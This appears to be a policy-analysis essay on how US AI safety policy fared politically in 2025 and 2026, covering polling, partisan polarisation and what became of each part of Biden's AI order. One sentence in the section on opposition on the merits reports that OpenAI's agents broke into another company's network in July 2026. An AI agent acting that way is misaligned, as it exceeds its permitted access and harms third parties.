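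Voters also don't see AI as belonging to one party. In the Associated Press poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An NBC News poll in March had a similar split, with 20% preferring Republicans, 19% Democrats and 33% neither (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). Republicans had a small edge in a September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). By the definition used earlier, the partisan coding of AI safety is still shallow among voters, though less so on speed and seriousness than on rules.

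### Public First's conservative project and Garrison's reply

People who campaign for AI safety disagree about how to respond to this agreement among voters. Some fear that if Democrats become the issue's most visible supporters, Republicans will turn against it, as many did with Biden's executive order. They think the movement needs conservative voices before the public associates the issue with one party. In July 2026, Public First Action, a political group that is backed by Anthropic and supports candidates from both parties, announced a $15 million conservative project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

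On 30 November, the LessWrong writer garrison (2026) replied to such fears in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*. Garrison argues that when a partisan takes up a cause that is both popular and prominent, the partisan looks better and the cause looks no worse. Trump faced fierce partisan criticism over tariffs and what the post calls the Minneapolis occupation, and backed down on both because they were unpopular. Republican attacks didn't make Biden want a looser border. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right wrote that they disliked him but he had a point.

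Most of these examples are about whether a president retreats, so they are little help in judging whether the other party's voters change their minds. The one about cameras does concern voters, but people who post replies to Sanders are hardly a representative sample of Republicans. Tariffs are also an imperfect precedent for AI. Financial markets fell sharply before Trump paused his broadest tariffs in April 2025, which added to the pressure from his critics. An AI slowdown would probably hurt technology shares, so market pressure would discourage him from supporting one. Garrison accepts that it will be extremely hard to get Trump to do anything he thinks is bad for the stock market.

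The polls support Garrison's view of voters reasonably well. Republican leaders had been attacking AI safety policy since late 2023, but nearly three years later 73% of their voters still put safety ahead of innovation. Democrats became much more vocal about catastrophic risk in September 2026, but the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast stayed about the same as in July. If Democratic support were turning Republicans away, the polls should show some sign of it by now. The low share of Republicans who call the risks very serious might be one, but that figure comes from a single YouGov poll, which can't show a decline.

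The argument also requires AI to be a prominent issue, which is less certain. In the May and June poll that Jain reported, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Politicians have little reason to fear voters who want safety rules but vote based on prices or immigration. September's warnings brought AI more attention, but it was rarely the main subject of the midterm campaign.

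Polarisation is a more plausible worry in Congress than among voters. A Republican senator may know that most Republicans in the state want safety rules and still fear an attack from Trump in a primary, which a small, committed group of voters decides. Any bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate, so a loss of support too small to change national polls could still stop it.

Garrison doesn't object to projects like Public First's, and calls funding for right-wing groups that work on AI risk "great for all the same reasons". Garrison's complaint is about donors who avoid partisan groups altogether. Garrison also expects groups to accept money from donors who fund the other side, except perhaps donors as well known for their politics as George Soros or Charles Koch. Some conservatives may now see Anthropic as almost that partisan, since Trump has attacked it as woke. A conservative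 who learns that Anthropic funds Public First's campaign could take that as a party cue.

Public First could check this before spending most of the $15 million. It could show Republicans the same advertisement with no sponsor, with a conservative group as sponsor, and with a note that Anthropic helped pay for it, then compare their support for safety rules.

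## Whether catastrophic-risk policy was lost because of the dispute over bias

Most Republican voters still wanted AI safety rules in 2026, so public opinion doesn't explain why Trump scrapped Biden's order. One explanation is that Republicans objected to Biden's equity rules and feared for free speech, and the rules about weapons and loss of control were scrapped too because they were in the same order. If that's right, measures that were separate from equity and speech should have survived.

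Another explanation is that Republicans opposed safety rules on their merits, because they thought the danger was imaginary or the rules were bad for business. If so, we would expect them to have attacked such rules even where bias wasn't an issue.

Some critics of the administration suspect that complaints about woke AI were a pretext, used to win support for deregulation from people who would otherwise have ignored it. If they are right, one would expect officials to have enforced their own rules against bias weakly while getting rid of other rules.

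Trump revoked the whole order at once, and his officials then had to decide which parts to keep, rewrite or abandon. Those decisions are better evidence of their motives than most of the speeches.

### What became of each part of Biden's order

| Part of the order | What happened to it | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty on developers | Ended in January 2025, with the permanent rule unfinished | Burdens on innovation |
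| Federal testing of models | Kept, renamed in 2025 and extended in 2026 | Innovation and national security |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | In doubt from May 2025, then replaced by a stricter policy in November 2026 | Safety and security of biological research |
| Civil rights guidance | Largely ended | Opposition to DEI |
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | Mostly kept, without the equity provisions | Less bureaucracy and faster adoption |

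In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required developers to report every quarter on models above Biden's computing threshold. Owners of the largest computing clusters would also have had to report, and both groups would have had to describe their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Commerce based the rule on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act and said its aim was national security, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

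The Act is still law, so Trump could have told Commerce to finish the rule and leave out discrimination. Commerce seems to have let the proposal lapse. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a government list of actions completed in fiscal 2025, has no entry for it under Commerce, though the list might not include abandoned proposals. In the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, in June 2026, Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, but did not mention bias.

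Federal testing did much better. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI and kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Under Biden it had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though it later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive. A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary test of cyber abilities. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Officials had cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him to sign, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. That change addressed delays to new models, a commercial concern unrelated to speech.

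DNA screening ended up stricter than Biden had left it. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), set out the screening condition that Biden's order attached to federal research grants. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on biological research that gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed the deadline, and in June 2026, more than 400 days after Trump's order, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to ask what had happened (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

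The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with screening software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the framework it replaced, it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories.

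Officials openly attacked the civil rights provisions. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department's office for contractors removed their guidance on AI and hiring discrimination, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. Trump later told the government to stop treating disparate impact as unlawful discrimination. The civil rights statutes did not change, so a rejected applicant can still sue, but is less likely to get help from a federal agency.

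### What M-25-21 kept

M-24-10, a 2024 memo from the White House budget office, set out Biden's safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI. In a March 2025 letter published by the ACLU (2025), a coalition of researchers and civil rights groups asked Russell Vought, the office's director, to keep the memo's public lists of AI uses and its minimum practices for risky systems. On 3 April Vought replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which gave the coalition most of what it wanted by keeping the lists and many of the practices.

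M-25-21 defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Vought listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, parole decisions, work with dangerous biological agents, and blocking or limiting the reach of protected speech. An agency using AI to flag misinformation for removal would therefore have to meet the same requirements as one using it to run a railway signal.

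Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment must cover possible effects on privacy and civil rights and, where relevant, describe what the data contain about legally protected groups. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. Agencies had a year to document these steps, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

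Small pilot projects are exempt from the rules if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The Federation of American Scientists describes this approach as more flexible and agency-driven than Biden's. Two agencies could therefore treat the same software quite differently.

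Friedler and Selbst (2025) found in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* that the two memos disagreed on only two important points. Biden's memo (M-24-10) required agencies to reduce disparities that would "decrease equity", while Vought's (M-25-21) covers only unlawful discrimination. Vought also dropped the duty to tell people when AI had affected a decision about them. Friedler had contributed to Biden's memo and may be inclined to see her work in Vought's, but its text supports the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* overstated the change in saying that civil rights considerations were "gone", though equity considerations were.

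Vought was evidently able to remove the equity rules without removing the testing. The reporting duty could have been edited in the same way, and more easily, because it hardly concerned discrimination. If discrimination had been the main objection, changing a sentence or two would have resolved it.

### How well "collateral damage" fits

Some people who campaign for AI safety accept a version of this explanation and blame their own side. They argue that an executive order has no Republican co-sponsors, so campaigners should not have pushed for one that only Democrats supported. They also think the order did little for safety, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway, and that it made the stronger measures they would need from Congress harder to pass. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wanted much less regulation than they did, also blamed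 Biden for bypassing Congress.

The defence of the order is that Congress looked unlikely to act soon, and that a company required to report bad test results has a reason to improve them. Bipartisan sponsorship also didn't guarantee a vote. The 2024 bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent had four Republican sponsors but never reached the full Senate for a vote.

DNA screening is the best evidence that catastrophic-risk policy was collateral damage in the dispute over bias. It came out of the same order as the reporting duty, had nothing to do with equity or speech, and survived. An article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, described Biden's framework as one step in a process that Trump had since accelerated. A conservative newspaper would be unlikely to describe the reporting duty that way.

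But screening had other advantages. The health department had issued guidance on it in 2010, long before anyone associated it with Biden. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's momentum to shared national security concerns, biosecurity incidents and industry support. Major DNA suppliers wanted a law that would also bind their less careful competitors. In June 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, a duty that would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

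Republicans also had their own reason to care about laboratory safety after Covid. Trump's May 2025 order suspended some federally funded gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He put "safety" in its title a month before his Commerce Secretary removed the word from the AI Safety Institute's name. DNA screening therefore shows that a measure associated with Biden could survive, but not that it survived because it didn't involve equity.

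Other measures were rescinded or put at risk even though they had no equity provisions. In January 2025 Biden's officials issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to much of the world. It had nothing to do with bias, and Trump's officials rescinded it that May. California's SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, was exposed to the federal campaign against state AI laws even though it doesn't regulate what models say. The view that safety policy was collateral damage in the dispute over bias therefore explains the institute's change of name and the suspicion surrounding its work quite well, but explains the end of the reporting duty poorly.

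### How well opposition on the merits fits

Goldman (2025) stated this view most clearly in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, published the day after the action plan came out. She wrote that "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, had displaced both the people who worked on fairness and those who warned of existential risk. She named three Trump advisers, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, as the ones promoting this position in Washington. If she is right, both camps lost because they wanted limits on developers, and separating them would have made little difference.

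Much of the record suggests that opposition to catastrophic-risk policy did not depend on the dispute over bias. Cruz called existential dangers "all theoretical" in 2024, and Thierer attacked the reporting duty before he turned to discrimination. Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026 were not about bias. Suspicion of regulatory capture doesn't depend on bias either, since it applies to any rule a large company seems to want.

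Industry opposition only partly explains the loss of the reporting duty. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, but there is much less evidence that they fought the reporting duty, which mostly required them to share information about tests they had already promised to run. The duty's loudest critics were free-market analysts and Republican politicians. Investors such as Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto for faster technological development in 2023, probably had more influence on the administration's general outlook than on this rule.

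This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Trump's officials did. They kept testing models for dangerous abilities, made DNA screening stricter, and in June 2026 forced Anthropic to take two models offline temporarily. People who thought the dangers were imaginary are unlikely to have done so. But the officials consistently avoided imposing a general, lasting legal duty on AI developers. CAISI tests models by agreement, M-25-21 binds agencies, and the DNA policy works through research grants. The order against Anthropic was compulsory, but it applied to one company for less than three weeks.

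Put that way, opposition on the merits fits better than the other explanations. It also allows for people changing their minds. Goldman predicted that if the safety camp regained influence, it would probably be because something went wrong and the public pushed back. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July 2026, Cruz and Thune negotiated with Klobuchar over a bill that would have gone well beyond the reporting requirement Biden had imposed. Cruz may have been more interested in overriding state laws, but Hawley had supported licensing since 2023 without that inducement.

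Those talks also provide a test of the collateral damage explanation, because the draft's main ideas didn't include equity or misinformation. The talks stalled anyway over how far the bill should go. Leaving out bias may have helped get Republicans to negotiate, but it wasn't enough to produce a bill.

### How well "pretext" fits

Figà-Talamanca (2025), in *The US's Action Plan to "Prevent Woke AI"*, argued that concern over woke AI often seems "merely a pretense for removing safeguards". He pointed out that Trump's advisers called almost any regulation they hadn't written "onerous" or "burdensome", and thought the word "woke" helped them vilify whatever slowed companies down.

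Officials' continued use of Grok shows that they have enforced the bias rules weakly, as the theory predicts. But sincere officials might have done no better, because neutrality is hard to define and few agencies have staff who can test for it.

Figà-Talamanca also observed that the plan was open about its aim of removing safeguards, which weakens his own argument. Trump had announced deregulation in the title of his January 2025 order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", so he had little need to disguise it. Republicans had also been complaining about censorship since the social media disputes of 2020, well before there was any AI regulation to remove. And a government interested only in deregulation would not have created yearly tests of political bias for its vendors, or exposed them to triple damages for false statements about neutrality.

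The December 2025 order on state AI laws is stronger evidence for his view, because it criticized Colorado's discrimination law for ideological bias but its remedies could also apply to SB 53. The complaint about bias seems to have been sincere for many Republicans and also useful to colleagues who wanted fewer rules for other reasons.

### If Biden had left equity out

Biden could have signed a shorter order in October 2023, containing only the reporting duty, model testing and DNA screening, and put civil rights in a separate document. Cruz would then have found it harder to say the reporting duty was a way to impose "woke" standards, and the Republican platform could hardly have said that the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". NIST might still have grouped bias with bioweapons in its guidance, since it had been writing about both before the order.

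Biden's order would have faced several objections even without its provisions on bias. Thierer and twenty state attorneys general thought Biden was misusing the Defense Production Act, and a shorter order would have relied on the same law. Biden would still have acted without Congress. Trump had also been promising for more than a year to cancel the order, and he revoked it along with dozens of unrelated ones.

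Trump's treatment of Biden's narrower documents suggests that separating catastrophic-risk policy from the dispute over bias might have helped a little. Trump put Biden's memorandum on AI in national security under review instead of revoking it immediately. He also kept a cybersecurity order Biden signed in his last week in office, and amended it in June 2025. But both documents dealt with subjects on which Republicans already wanted the government to act, and neither placed a general reporting duty on AI developers.

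The Senate bill of July 2024 came closest to testing whether catastrophic-risk policy failed because of the dispute over bias. It combined voluntary testing of AI with Cruz's own ban on equity guidance, and he still didn't support it.

A compulsory reporting duty would therefore probably have ended in 2025 even if Biden had left equity out. Voluntary testing might have kept its old name and avoided some of that year's uncertainty, and the science office might have revised the DNA framework without leaving it in doubt for 18 months. Loss of control might also have stayed on the federal list of risks to test for, though Cruz's and Lofgren's doubts about speculative dangers make that less likely. But by leaving equity out, Biden would have risked losing the support of civil rights groups, who had worked on AI policy for much longer than most of the people worried about catastrophe.
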